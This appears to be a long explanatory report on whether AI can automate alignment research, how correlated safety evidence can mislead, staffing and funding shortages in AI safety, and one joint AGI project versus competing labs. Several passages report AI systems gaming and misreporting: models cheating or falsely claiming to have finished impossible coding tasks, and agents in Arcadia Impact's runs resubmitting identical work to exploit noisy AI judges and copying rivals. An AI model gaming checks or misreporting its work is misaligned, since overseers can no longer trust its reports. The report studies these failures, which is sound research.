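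Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that current models misreport their work. In developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

The last premise is that researchers might not correct an overconfident assessment in time. Most sciences recover from bad judgement by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, but physicists gave up the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Fields whose hypotheses are harder to test, such as psychology, correct themselves less well. In alignment, an overconfident assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system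 before anyone found the mistake. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the lack of retries, but he applies it to the alignment method, while Bowkis and colleagues apply it to the judgement that the method has worked.

### Ten studies with one shared assumption

Combining evidence can go wrong even if every study reports its own uncertainty correctly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of how agents behave, for instance that training mainly selects one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate.

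Suppose that each of ten studies has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰). Now suppose that they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and that all ten are wrong if it is. The chance that all ten are wrong rises to at least 5%, roughly half a million times higher.

| Evidence | Chance that all of it is wrong |
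|---|---|
| Ten independent studies | 0.00001% |
| Ten studies with a 5% chance of one shared flaw | 5% |
| A hundred studies with the same 5% chance | 5% |
| Two groups of ten, each with its own unrelated 5% chance | 0.25% |

If a developer initially thinks a model is as likely to be scheming as not, ten favourable results from independent studies should reduce its estimate to about one in ten million. The possible shared flaw should keep the estimate close to 5%. (This assumes that a study never mistakes a safe model for a scheming one.) Paying for ninety more studies of the same kind would not help. The developer would learn much more from ten studies based on different assumptions, but to commission them it has to know which assumptions the first ten share.

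Some dependencies are hard to find. If two coins are tossed and a third is placed to show whether they match, any two of the three are independent, but any two together determine the third. Groups of papers can depend on one another in the same way, so comparing them in pairs may not reveal the dependency. Dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once. Bowkis and colleagues think techniques from safety engineering and forecasting may help. Safety engineers already use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another.

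### Teaching agents to judge

If people's approval is an unreliable guide on these tasks, developers can't simply train agents on it. Bowkis and colleagues see two alternatives, neither of which is ready.

Developers could train agents on related tasks that are easier to check and hope that the skill carries over. For example, they might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will then design good experiments on honesty. But if those tests don't measure honesty well, the agent learns to predict the results of bad tests.

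Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper and was formerly the institute's chief scientist, gave an example of poor generalisation in an interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in June 2026. Around 2022, Irving's colleagues at DeepMind had a chatbot called Sparrow that mostly avoided racist answers to factual questions. When they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Sparrow was far weaker than today's models, and Irving accepts that generalisation may improve with capability, but he doesn't think developers should rely on it as much as they do.

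The other alternative is scalable oversight, which usually breaks a hard question into easier ones. Some of these will still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the real model. The answers are also probabilities that depend on one another, and existing methods have no good way to combine them.

An experiment without any AI shows how this kind of oversight can fail. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who had not seen the problems' context. She fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but a dishonest debater could still win with a long, complicated, false argument in which neither debater could find the flaw. The honest debater could only complain that there must be a mistake somewhere. Irving told Reed that researchers still have no good solution.

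### Leike's answer

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that people don't have to align superintelligence directly. They only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they have reason to trust with it. They will be able to understand its work, because alignment research is their own field. If people could eventually work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher could too. A developer could run many copies of it, so if Leike is right, spending on computing power could produce much of the missing knowledge.

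Leike thinks such a researcher is in sight. Claude now writes almost all of his team's research code, runs standard experiments mostly by itself and does most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll around the release of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's alignment managers were willing to give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Researchers can also measure progress in many areas, for example with PGR or automated audits. Decisions that depend on research taste take up little of their time, and if models remain bad at them, Leike suggests having models try many ideas, filter the findings and repeat the most interesting experiments several times. Repetition guards against chance results but not against a false assumption that every repetition shares.

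He also reports that Anthropic focused its scalable oversight research on hard fuzzy tasks for a good part of 2025 and made little progress. Skilled people at a leading company worked on the problem for months, but they lacked the knowledge to solve it and still don't really know why their methods didn't work. Their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they have correct answers don't benefit from reasoning, so their techniques add little. If that is right, part of the problem may be a shortage of suitable tasks with known answers, which a richer developer could pay experts to create.

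Jacob Pfau, who also co-wrote the institute's paper, challenged Leike in the comments under the essay. He argued that human science is trustworthy because independent groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, which wouldn't happen in a field staffed by copies of one model. He added that every long piece of technical work involves too many fuzzy judgements for anyone to check, including which patterns in the data an agent mentions. Leike replied that people would keep evaluating the important results for some time and could correct shared errors by changing the agents' instructions. He thought most of the small judgements didn't matter much, but agreed that improving performance on fuzzy tasks was one of the plan's biggest weak points.

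The two sides agree that models are poor at fuzzy tasks, but they disagree about whether experts who can follow a piece of research will also notice what is wrong with it.

### Empirical and conceptual research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in an April 2025 essay that whether people can safely automate alignment research depends on the kind of research. Some research aims to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. Other research resembles ordinary experimental science, where researchers have to interpret the results but can test their interpretations with predictions and further experiments. He calls alignment research of this sort empirical, and he is fairly optimistic about automating it, because people have a good record of judging research in biology and physics. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to work out how to evaluate AI's scientific work in general.

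Conceptual research has no such check. People reach a view by thinking and arguing, as in philosophy or forecasting the distant future, and they often still disagree. In alignment, this research includes identifying new kinds of danger and devising approaches that nobody can test yet. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build a trustworthy automated researcher without major conceptual advances. That researcher could run huge numbers of experiments on oversight and the inner workings of models, which would also help people evaluate conceptual work.

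But Carlsmith also says that any safety case for the automated researcher would be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine diverse evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues are worried about this step. Carlsmith's division therefore suggests that automation could supply plenty of evidence while leaving the final judgement about as hard as before. *Automation collapse*, a related online essay, argues that if developers validate automated alignment research by empirical testing, people will still have to do the safety assurance.

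Carlsmith raises another problem for Leike's view that experts can simply read an agent's work. When researchers judge a colleague's paper, they usually have good evidence that the colleague was trying to get the answer right. They may not have this evidence about an AI agent, so they have to catch more of the faults by checking the paper.

Africa (2026) identifies a similar main bottleneck in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* AI is rapidly automating the technical work, but people still have to turn vague concerns into precise questions and decide which directions matter. In March 2026, he thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months, and he advised funders to stop paying for more capacity to implement experiments.

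### Will there be a period for AI to solve the problem?

Even a trustworthy automated researcher might arrive too late. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, doubts that there will be a clear gap between the first AI that can do expert research by itself and the widespread use of powerful agents. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, published in January 2025, he gives two reasons. AI's abilities are uneven, so people may recognise AGI only in retrospect, and many competing companies and countries are deploying AI as they develop it. A joint project could remove the second reason by keeping its best automated researcher for internal use while it worked on alignment. But AI's abilities would still be uneven, so the project might never reach an obvious moment to stop other work and turn to safety.

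Barak also doubts that one brilliant idea will solve the problem, which contrasts with Yudkowsky's comparison to the ReLU. He expects safety to need several imperfect layers of defence, as computer security does, and much of that infrastructure has to exist before anyone can use new discoveries. Security experts knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method of checking that data has not changed, in 1996. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it as late as 2020. So he would rather spend a fixed and sufficiently high share of compute on safety at all times than plan for a special period of safety research. (In the race equations, a fixed share can make a large difference over a limited period but doesn't change the long-run outcome.)

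*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that structural barriers are the main bottleneck in alignment research and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It disputes the claim about automation that a lack of capability limits alignment research, which will therefore speed up as AI becomes more dangerous. Some researchers and forecasters conclude from this claim that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

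Institutional capacity is separate from both knowledge of alignment and resources such as money and chips. When OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, for example, it had chips but no arrangement that reliably delivered them to the team. A joint project could pay for better institutions, though not necessarily at short notice. If recruiting independent reviewers and agreeing on their powers took two years, that work would have to start long before a six-month critical period.

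### Three automated runs at Arcadia Impact

Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team uses AI agents for research, examined three of its own runs to see how such work goes wrong. In each run, four to six Claude agents submitted findings to a shared leaderboard and read one another's work. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. The researchers also paused the agents' work at intervals and asked a copy of each agent what its goal was and whether it would behave differently without the competition. The agents could lie, but many of their replies were frank.

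In the first run, the agents had to teach a model groups of artificial concepts without making it less coherent. The scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, an expert in the task, read the run and reported that everything had gone well. But the check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor, and another had submitted more than ten nearly identical versions in a row, hoping that one would score higher by chance. The researcher had missed this behavior, although it did not ruin the result.

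The second run went best, by accident. The agents had to plant a backdoor that would survive further training. Their first attempts got the highest possible score, so they designed harder tests and found a method that worked. The agents' own measures led to a correct and useful result here, although Bowkis and colleagues worry that agents will create flawed measures of success and then optimise for them. The result was hard to confirm because the agents described their work in increasingly incomprehensible language.

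The third task was the fuzziest. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had taken over the AI safety community, and AI judges scored the drafts. The judges gave the same content 5.75 one time and 3.0 another. The agents noticed this inconsistency and repeatedly resubmitted the same text to get a lucky score. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. When the researchers told the agents to try something new, they made slightly larger edits and then went back to resubmitting. The researchers acknowledge that asking the agents to argue for a conclusion fixed in advance may have encouraged this behaviour.

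They repeated the second and third tasks and got much the same behaviour, even though they used a different Claude model to repeat the third. On that task, both models independently chose the same main piece of evidence, the share of changes to a popular testing tool that Claude had written, though nobody had suggested it. A project that ran the task twice would therefore not have got an independent second opinion.

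### Which premises have support

There is good evidence that safety assessments depend on fuzzy judgement. Anthropic's case for low risk, which METR reviewed, relied on combining several pieces of evidence that were weak on their own. Leike's account of 2025 supports the claim that developers don't know how to train models for tasks that require this kind of judgement.

Some evidence also supports the claim that AI research is unusually correlated. Arcadia's repeated runs converged, and so did the ideas of Anthropic's agents in August. However, agents that choose the same methods don't necessarily make the same errors, and only shared errors would put a safety assessment at risk.

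The claim that AI errors are harder to catch than human ones is mostly untested. An expert missed something in Arcadia's first run, but there was no human team to compare it with. The evidence so far also doesn't show that correction will come too late. In 2026, Anthropic learned from real incidents that its tests had underestimated some faults, and it had time to respond. Irving expects a "phase shift" beyond human level, where people can no longer tell what the models are doing, and evidence from weaker models can't settle whether he is right.

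Bowkis and colleagues have not concluded that automation is hopeless. Irving and Pfau have since helped to found Resolution, a nonprofit that is investing heavily in automated alignment research and hopes to raise an initial $100–150 million. Its founders want to combine experiments with mathematical theory, so that two different kinds of check can catch a false result. They are still not confident that automation will work in time, even if no AI is scheming.

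A test could show which side is right about the untested premise. Bowkis and colleagues propose using finished research projects whose results came out after an agent's training data ends. Teams of agents and teams of people could work from the same early notes, reach conclusions and attach a probability to each. Experts would then review the work without knowing the answers or which team had written what. If Leike is right, the reviewers should catch the agents' errors about as often as the people's, and conclusions that survive review with a stated probability of 95% should be right about 95% of the time. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, the reviewers should miss more of the agents' errors than of the people's, and the agents' combined conclusions should be overconfident.

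The projects would have to come from many unrelated areas. Otherwise a single shared mistake could spoil dozens of conclusions, and the agents would look much less or more reliable than they are depending on whether they happened to make it. Researchers could also vary how much training on human approval the agents had received, to see whether it makes the remaining errors harder to find. This work would require a lot of expert time but no theory of alignment, so a well-funded developer could begin now. Because it would test only questions that people had been able to answer, it could check Leike's claim about a human-level researcher but not show whether anyone could judge the work of that researcher's more capable successors.

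## Money and staff in the AI safety field

The test Bowkis and colleagues propose would take a lot of experts' time. Many people who fund or run AI safety organisations think experienced staff are already much scarcer than money. If they are right, a joint project with a far bigger budget than today's labs could still struggle to find the people it needed.

### A large donation or a strong hire

An organisation is funding-constrained if lack of money is the main limit on its work, and talent-constrained if the main limit is lack of suitable staff. A simple test is to ask its leaders whether another large donation or another strong hire would help more. *Talent vs. funding constraints*, an EA Forum entry, compares two organisations with ten staff each. The talent-constrained one has $5 million a year and has spent a year looking for new staff without finding anyone suitable. The funding-constrained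 one has under $1 million, which barely covers its costs, and cannot afford to hire the good people who apply.

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, used a more exact version of the test in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). A field is short of a particular kind of talent if one more paid worker of that kind would produce much more progress than a donation equal to their salary. The organisation asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was about £100,000, and two were in the millions.

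*Talent vs funding constraints* cites Vipul Naik, who raised the objection in 2014 that an employer who can't find staff should pay more. 80,000 Hours replied in a later clarification of its advice that higher salaries may attract few extra people and can cost more than they seem to. Suppose ten people earn $100,000 each and it takes 10% more to attract an eleventh. If the employer gives everyone the same raise, its wage bill goes from $1 million to $1.21 million, so the new person costs $210,000. Higher pay may also just move a rare specialist from one safety organisation to another, which doesn't help the field as a whole.

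In the same clarification, 80,000 Hours admitted that the word "talent" had confused people. Fields usually lack specific skills, such as the ability to run a small research institute, which many talented people don't have. An organisation can also have enough money and applicants but be unable to manage more staff, or lack insight into what to do next. The objection to a joint project is about this lack of insight.

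### Before and after FTX

When 80,000 Hours wrote about AI safety in 2015, Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for safety research. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it thought was enough to fund the remaining good proposals. Other rich donors were interested but doubted that there were enough capable researchers. The skills took many years to learn and few people wanted to learn them, so 80,000 Hours thought higher salaries would not help much. Some funders also doubted that the research could succeed and wanted somebody to show that progress was possible. Earlier demonstrations of progress had brought in much more money, so a lack of knowledge was one of the things keeping money out of the field.

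By July 2021 there was far more money. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) estimated, very roughly, that donors had committed $46 billion to the causes favoured by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. The founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, accounted for $16.5 billion of this. AI safety was only one of the causes. The movement was giving away only about $420 million a year, and 80,000 Hours thought it increasingly needed people who could run big projects, evaluate grants and think of good ways to spend large sums. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, called this a "funding overhang", but said in its *The growth of effective altruism* that the phrase had probably been a mistake, because the money was available only to projects that met a high standard.

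FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. According to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, a review from late 2023, the bankruptcy removed several hundred million dollars a year of expected funding. 80,000 Hours (2023) stopped listing founding new projects as a priority career, partly because there was less money and partly because so many new projects had already started.

The AI safety field was short of money after it lost FTX's funding, which suggests that a lack of people was not its only limit. In July 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth, quoted in *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, reported that grantmakers had gone from lacking projects to lacking money within a month or two. One funding round had received many more promising applications than it could pay for. At the same time, Open Philanthropy, one of the field's largest funders,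 had only one grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety and could not assess every plausible application. We don't know how much the unfunded projects would have achieved.

### Three shortages in 2026

In May 2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) expected to make about $1 billion of AI grants that year with money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In 2023 it had planned to give $700 million across all causes. lukeprog, who leads a team at Coefficient Giving, writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that dozens of donors hope to put tens of billions more into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but too few people can find and assess things to fund. lukeprog expects a new grantmaker there to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.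 At $30 million each, 33 people could move the whole $1 billion. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about hiring, puts the number of AI safety grantmakers worldwide at 30 to 60, so ten more would be a large addition.

Readers of the post disputed the shortage. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has occasionally been a temporary grantmaker for another fund, said he could name five organisations that would make good use of an extra $10 million. lukeprog answered that an organisation may want other funders, may not offer enough benefit per extra dollar, or may be waiting for someone at Coefficient Giving to have time to look at it again. Another reader, Marcus Abramovitch, estimated that the field had about 1,400 full-time staff and 50 grantmakers, or 28 staff per grantmaker, and suspected that a grantmaker could handle more. A Coefficient Giving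 employee thought 1,400 was too low and said the slowest part of the job was creating new projects, which means finding a gap in the field and persuading a good founder to fill it.

A third reader asked why Coefficient Giving didn't simply investigate its grants less thoroughly. Its current staff could then spend the money, but they would make more mistakes. So the shortage depends partly on how sure a funder wants to be that a project is worthwhile. Coefficient Giving thinks some people can tell good projects from bad, but too few. Yudkowsky doubts that the field's funders can tell at all.

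In late 2025, MATS Research, which trains new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and heard that the field lacks senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. Even with enough money, each senior researcher can guide only a few people before quality suffers, so organisations mostly hire people who need little supervision. Some large organisations had room for more staff but could not get their own management to approve the posts. MATS's report gives impressions from the interviews and does not measure the size of the shortage.

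Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run training programmes, think the scarcest people are generalists, who manage programmes and organisations. They count more than 20 research fellowships, which expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, and about seven fellowships for other roles, which expected to train about 300. A research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a vacancy for other work may attract hundreds of applications but only five or fewer from people who meet the main requirements.

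They also write, "Our bottleneck isn't funding or ideas, it's people." They mean ideas that governments and AI companies could implement now. The field could have plenty of these without knowing how to align superhuman AI, so the statement is consistent with the claim that alignment is short of knowledge.

All four organisations had a stake in what they reported. lukeprog's post was a job advertisement, with a deadline extended because too few people had applied. Kairos and Constellation were launching a residency for generalists. MATS was asking for donations, and the funders it thanks include Coefficient Giving and the fund for which Alexander has worked. MATS trains junior researchers, so its finding that the field struggles to absorb them is awkward for it and therefore a little more convincing. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that most public information about hiring comes from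 a few such organisations.

All three claims may still be right, since a field can lack several things at once. Few people can make good decisions without close supervision, and this is a common cause of the shortages. Coefficient Giving, for example, has hired grantmakers straight from university and says they did well, but lukeprog writes that it can hire only a limited number before it needs more experienced managers.

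### One senior researcher and five juniors

Suppose that each senior researcher can guide five juniors, and that juniors achieve little without guidance. The number doing useful work is then the smaller of two numbers:

juniors at work = min(suitable applicants, 5 × senior researchers)

The table starts with 100 senior researchers and 2,000 suitable applicants, and then changes one thing at a time.

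| | Senior researchers | Juniors each can guide | Suitable applicants | Juniors at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 5 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Twice as many applicants | 100 | 5 | 4,000 | 500 |
| Managers take over some of the guidance | 100 | 7 | 2,000 | 700 |
| Twice as many senior researchers | 200 | 5 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

In this example, paying for more fellowships would disappoint more applicants without producing more research. Hiring research managers would help. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that they don't have to be great researchers, though they are also hard to find.

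Most new senior researchers have to come from today's juniors. Suppose that a junior needs four years to become senior, and that half of the 500 stay that long. If none of the original 100 leave, the field will have 350 senior researchers after four years, enough to guide 1,750 juniors. If better pay persuaded 80% of the juniors to stay, it would have 500 senior researchers, enough to guide 2,500 juniors. Money therefore makes a big difference after four years, but very little before then. A project that expected to build superhuman AI in two years would get none of these new senior researchers in time.

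The number of new researchers is large compared with the size of the field. MATS reports that 80% of the people it trained before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If the same were true of 2,000 fellows this year, 1,600 people would enter the field. If each senior researcher guided five of them, this would take 320 senior researchers with no other juniors to guide. The number of entrants is probably lower, because the 80% figure is likely too high for less prestigious programmes and the total may count people who go through several fellowships more than once.

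Senior researchers are valuable for their knowledge, much of which is hard to write down. MATS Research calls this research taste, which it describes as the ability to choose promising directions, plan projects of a sensible size and decide what matters most without constant guidance. People develop it largely by running projects, seeing which ones fail and having someone more experienced explain why. A rich developer can pay for the experiments and the mentor's time, but the learner still has to work through enough projects to develop this ability.

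Employers also find this judgement hard to recognise. Some told MATS that a three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close supervision. AI tools may make good judgement even more important, because junior engineers often accept a model's bad program designs, which experienced engineers notice.

Hiring preferences also affect the search for new methods. MATS found that most demand is for people who can quickly run experiments within an existing research programme, so for now money for salaries mostly pays for more work on existing approaches. Most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expect people who create entirely new approaches to become more valuable within two years, as AI does more of the routine experiments.

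Even a large number of senior researchers might lack the judgement that superhuman AI requires, because they have practised only on systems whose behaviour people can check.

### Paying outside experts

A joint project could try to avoid the shortage by hiring brilliant people from other fields. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that paying well-known geniuses $5 million each would not produce great alignment work. They proved their ability in fields where people can quickly tell good results from bad, and may do much worse in fields where this is hard. They probably would not know where the real difficulties were. He adds that the funders couldn't judge the work unless he evaluated all of it himself, which he doesn't have the stamina to do.

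He concedes that very talented people who are genuinely interested and have done the reading are more likely than a random person to make an important contribution, especially if they are in their twenties. He also has more hope, though not much, for a scheme that separates large rewards for anyone who has already done good work from advance payments to people who might do it later. But somebody would still have to recognise the good work before rewarding it, so the scheme does not solve the problem he considers central.

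Yudkowsky objects mainly to the idea that high pay would attract the right people and direct them to the right problems. He doesn't seem to think that outsiders are incapable of the work. In his description of a world that is handling the danger well, half of the people who would have gone into string theory have gone into alignment instead and made real progress. The edition that MIRI updated in May 2025 leaves out the passage about $5 million but keeps the one about string theorists. That part of the essay is abridged, so the omission doesn't show that he changed his mind.

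His other well-known claim, that a billion dollars would produce mostly noise, was hypothetical when he made it in 2022. Coefficient Giving now expects to spend about that much in a year. That spending will test his claim only imperfectly, because much of the money pays for work on policy, security and public communication, which could succeed or fail regardless of what happens in alignment research.

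Some people who were unimpressed by the field's progress in 2023 blamed its small size. They estimated that there were about 300 technical safety researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people doing machine learning research. Few of the 300 worked directly on how to supervise AI more capable than people, and OpenAI had around seven people working on alignment methods for superhuman systems. They argued that far less effort had gone into alignment than into building GPT-4, so the lack of a solution was almost no evidence about whether one was possible. They wanted the best machine learning researchers to work on the problem, with billions of dollars in funding.

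This is a good answer to anyone who treats the field's slow progress as proof that more people would achieve nothing, but it gives only weak reasons to expect that they would succeed. Researchers building GPT-4 could measure their progress, so adding skilled people was likely to help. On the core problem of alignment, researchers may not be able to tell which new people are making progress. The argument also includes the concession that OpenAI wanted more alignment researchers in 2023 but few great ones were available, so the field was small partly because money had not been enough to enlarge it.

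There were about 20 full-time technical AI safety researchers at the end of 2016, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, and about 300 in 2022. By September 2025 there were around 600, and the number of people in policy and other non-technical safety work had risen from about 100 to 500. These figures cover staff at known safety organisations and leave out many academics. Kairos and Constellation write of "a few thousand researchers" in 2026, probably using a broader definition.

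By the narrower counts, technical staff doubled in about three years. That is fast for a research field, but 600 people is still far fewer than the number working on AI capabilities. The counts also don't show how many of the new researchers work on supervising superhuman systems, and the main complaint in 2023 was that too few people did.

### Moving capability researchers to safety

A joint project could also staff safety work with the many excellent researchers AI companies already employ to make models more capable. A company that moved half of its capabilities researchers to safety would expect its rivals to overtake it. A project without rivals could make that move at once, and would not have to persuade anybody to change employer. If the estimate of 100,000 machine learning researchers was about right, moving only 1% of them in 2023 would have more than quadrupled the number of technical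 safety researchers.

The project would still have to supervise them. Suppose that it employs 2,000 capability researchers and 200 senior safety researchers, each able to guide five newcomers. It could move 1,000 people without difficulty, but if it moved 1,500, a third of them would have no one to guide them. This may be too pessimistic, because many of the newcomers would be experienced scientists who already know how to plan experiments and manage a team. They might need advice only on what makes alignment different, and one safety researcher could perhaps advise twenty of them. (Some research also can't be divided among more people, however good they are.)

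MATS Research distinguishes people who study new safety methods from those who build the methods into commercial models. The second group has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. This takes years of engineering experience and knowledge of the company's own systems, so AI companies mostly fill these safety jobs with engineers they already employ.

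Capability engineers therefore seem well suited to applying known safety methods, and a much larger effort to apply them could probably find the staff. However, MATS reports only whom the companies choose, not how well these people perform compared with specialists.

The evidence is thinner for research on new methods. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist when he turned to alignment in 2023, and the Superalignment team published its paper on weak-to-strong supervision within six months. But he had chosen to work on the problem and had help from people who had studied it for years. A large group of researchers reassigned by their managers might be less interested. When 80,000 Hours listed what the field lacked, it asked for machine learning researchers who could do field-defining work and also understood and cared about alignment, a much smaller group than good machine learning researchers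 in general.

Kairos and Constellation think that additional researchers already contribute less than they used to, especially those outside the top 10%. This is only their impression, but it suggests that which researchers a project moves matters more than how many. The best capabilities researchers might well be in that top 10%, and few of them would apply for a fellowship, so a joint project could reach people the field's usual recruitment misses. Moving them would also slow capabilities work, even if they turned out to be mediocre at alignment.

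## One joint project or several competing labs

A joint project could move more people to alignment than a company with close rivals, but they would all work under the same leaders. If those leaders backed the wrong approach, there might be no other lab trying a different one. Merging labs could therefore make a shortage of knowledge worse. But competing labs build ever more capable systems while they look for a solution, and a single bad system might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

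### Why duplicate research can be worth paying for

In the late 1950s the economist Richard Nelson studied a similar problem at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. The Air Force often had to develop a new aircraft or missile without knowing which design would work. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended paying for several designs at once when the advance sought is large, nobody is sure which design is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system.

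Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through an example from the better-known version of the argument, which Nelson published in 1961. A prototype fighter costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The design has a 40% chance of being good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes a good design if it has one and a poor one otherwise.

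| Prototypes built at once | Chance of at least one good design | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| 2 | 64% | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| 3 | 78% | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| 4 | 87% | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |

The second prototype saves more than it costs, because the Air Force is less likely to end up finishing a poor design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best. Nelson concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

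Scherer adds an option that Nelson left out, in which the Air Force builds one prototype at a time and stops as soon as it has a good one. With a limit of three prototypes, this would cost only $80.4 million on average but take 65.7 months. Running projects in parallel is therefore largely a way to save time, which matters less to a developer without rivals. In another of Scherer's calculations, each approach has a 1% chance of success. If the developer makes all its attempts in the first year, the most profitable plan covers 108 approaches and has a 66% chance of success. If it can spread them over four years, the most profitable plan covers up to 264 approaches and has a 93% chance.

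Alignment fits most of Nelson's conditions. Researchers are seeking a large advance, people disagree about which approach is best, and experiments on small models cost far less than training a leading one. But the Air Force can use a test flight to find out which design is good. If alignment researchers can't tell which method works, as Yudkowsky fears, they would have no good way to choose among ten approaches.

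### How independent the attempts are

If three approaches each have a 20% chance of working and are independent, the chance that at least one works is 49% (1 − 0.8³ = 0.488). If they all depend on the same assumption and so succeed or fail together, the chance is 20%. If these two cases are equally likely, the chance is about 34%.

Letina's *The road not taken* shows, in a mathematical model of competing firms, that a merger reduces both the variety of research projects and the duplication among them. Less duplication could free money for more approaches to alignment, because each leading AI lab pays to train its own very similar model. Suppose three labs each have 10 units of compute, and each uses 8 to train a model and 2 to try one approach to alignment. If they merged and trained only one such model, they would have 22 units left, enough for eleven approaches. If those approaches were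 independent and each had a 20% chance of success, there would be a 91% chance that at least one succeeded.

The merged project would have to choose to spend its savings this way. If it instead used all 30 units to train a bigger model, it would have a more dangerous system and less variety than the separate labs.

### Three developers, three chances of disaster

Now suppose each of three developers has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 27% (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271). This is the same calculation as before, except that a single occurrence is bad instead of good.

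To compare the two effects, suppose that each approach has a 20% chance of producing a reliable way to align superhuman AI. A developer that has the method builds a safe system. A developer without it builds its system anyway, with a chance d of causing a catastrophe. If three labs try independent approaches and share what they find, the chance of a catastrophe is

0.8³ × (1 − (1 − d)³)

The first factor is the chance that nobody finds the method, and the second is the chance that at least one of three unaligned systems causes a catastrophe. The table compares this arrangement with three others.

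| Arrangement | Chance of catastrophe if d is 10% | If d is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One project, one approach | 8% | 72% |
| One project, three independent approaches | 5% | 46% |
| Three labs, three approaches, findings shared | 14% | 51% |
| Three labs, three approaches, findings kept secret | 22% | 98% |

One project with three approaches does best in both columns. But if a merger would leave only one approach, the better choice depends on how dangerous it is to build without a method. Three labs that share their findings are more dangerous than one project with a single approach when d is 10%, but safer when d is 90%. At 90%, one unaligned system is so likely to cause a catastrophe that two more add little danger, while the extra approaches are as useful as before. The two are equally dangerous when d is about 60%.

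Pessimists may still have reason to prefer one project, because someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky would also think that each approach is very unlikely to work. If each approach has a 1% chance of working instead of 20%, and d is 90%, three labs that share have a 97% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 89% for one project.

Secrecy removes most of the benefit of having several labs. If one lab finds an alignment method and keeps it secret, the others go on building unaligned systems. Sharing results has a drawback too, because labs that read one another's work may drift towards the same approach, which makes their next attempts less independent.

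The example assumes that unaligned systems fail independently. If all three labs made the same mistake, their systems might fail together, and three labs would be little more dangerous than one and little more likely to find a solution. The example also assumes that every developer builds whether or not it has a method, but a project with a monopoly could wait until it had one.

### The case against a single Western project

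In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare the two arrangements in detail. They find it very unclear whether merging the Western projects would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it is "probably net bad".

They agree that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the merged project might still race one another, and governments could restrain separate companies through regulation. Competition can also make companies safer by giving them reasons to look for faults in their rivals' systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer models if customers can tell the difference.

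A merged US project could either lengthen or shorten the US lead over China. Pooling chips might lengthen it, which would give the US more time to slow down later. But China might centralise too, and the merged project might lose speed through bureaucracy or a lack of innovation. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might also find it harder to pause when it mattered.

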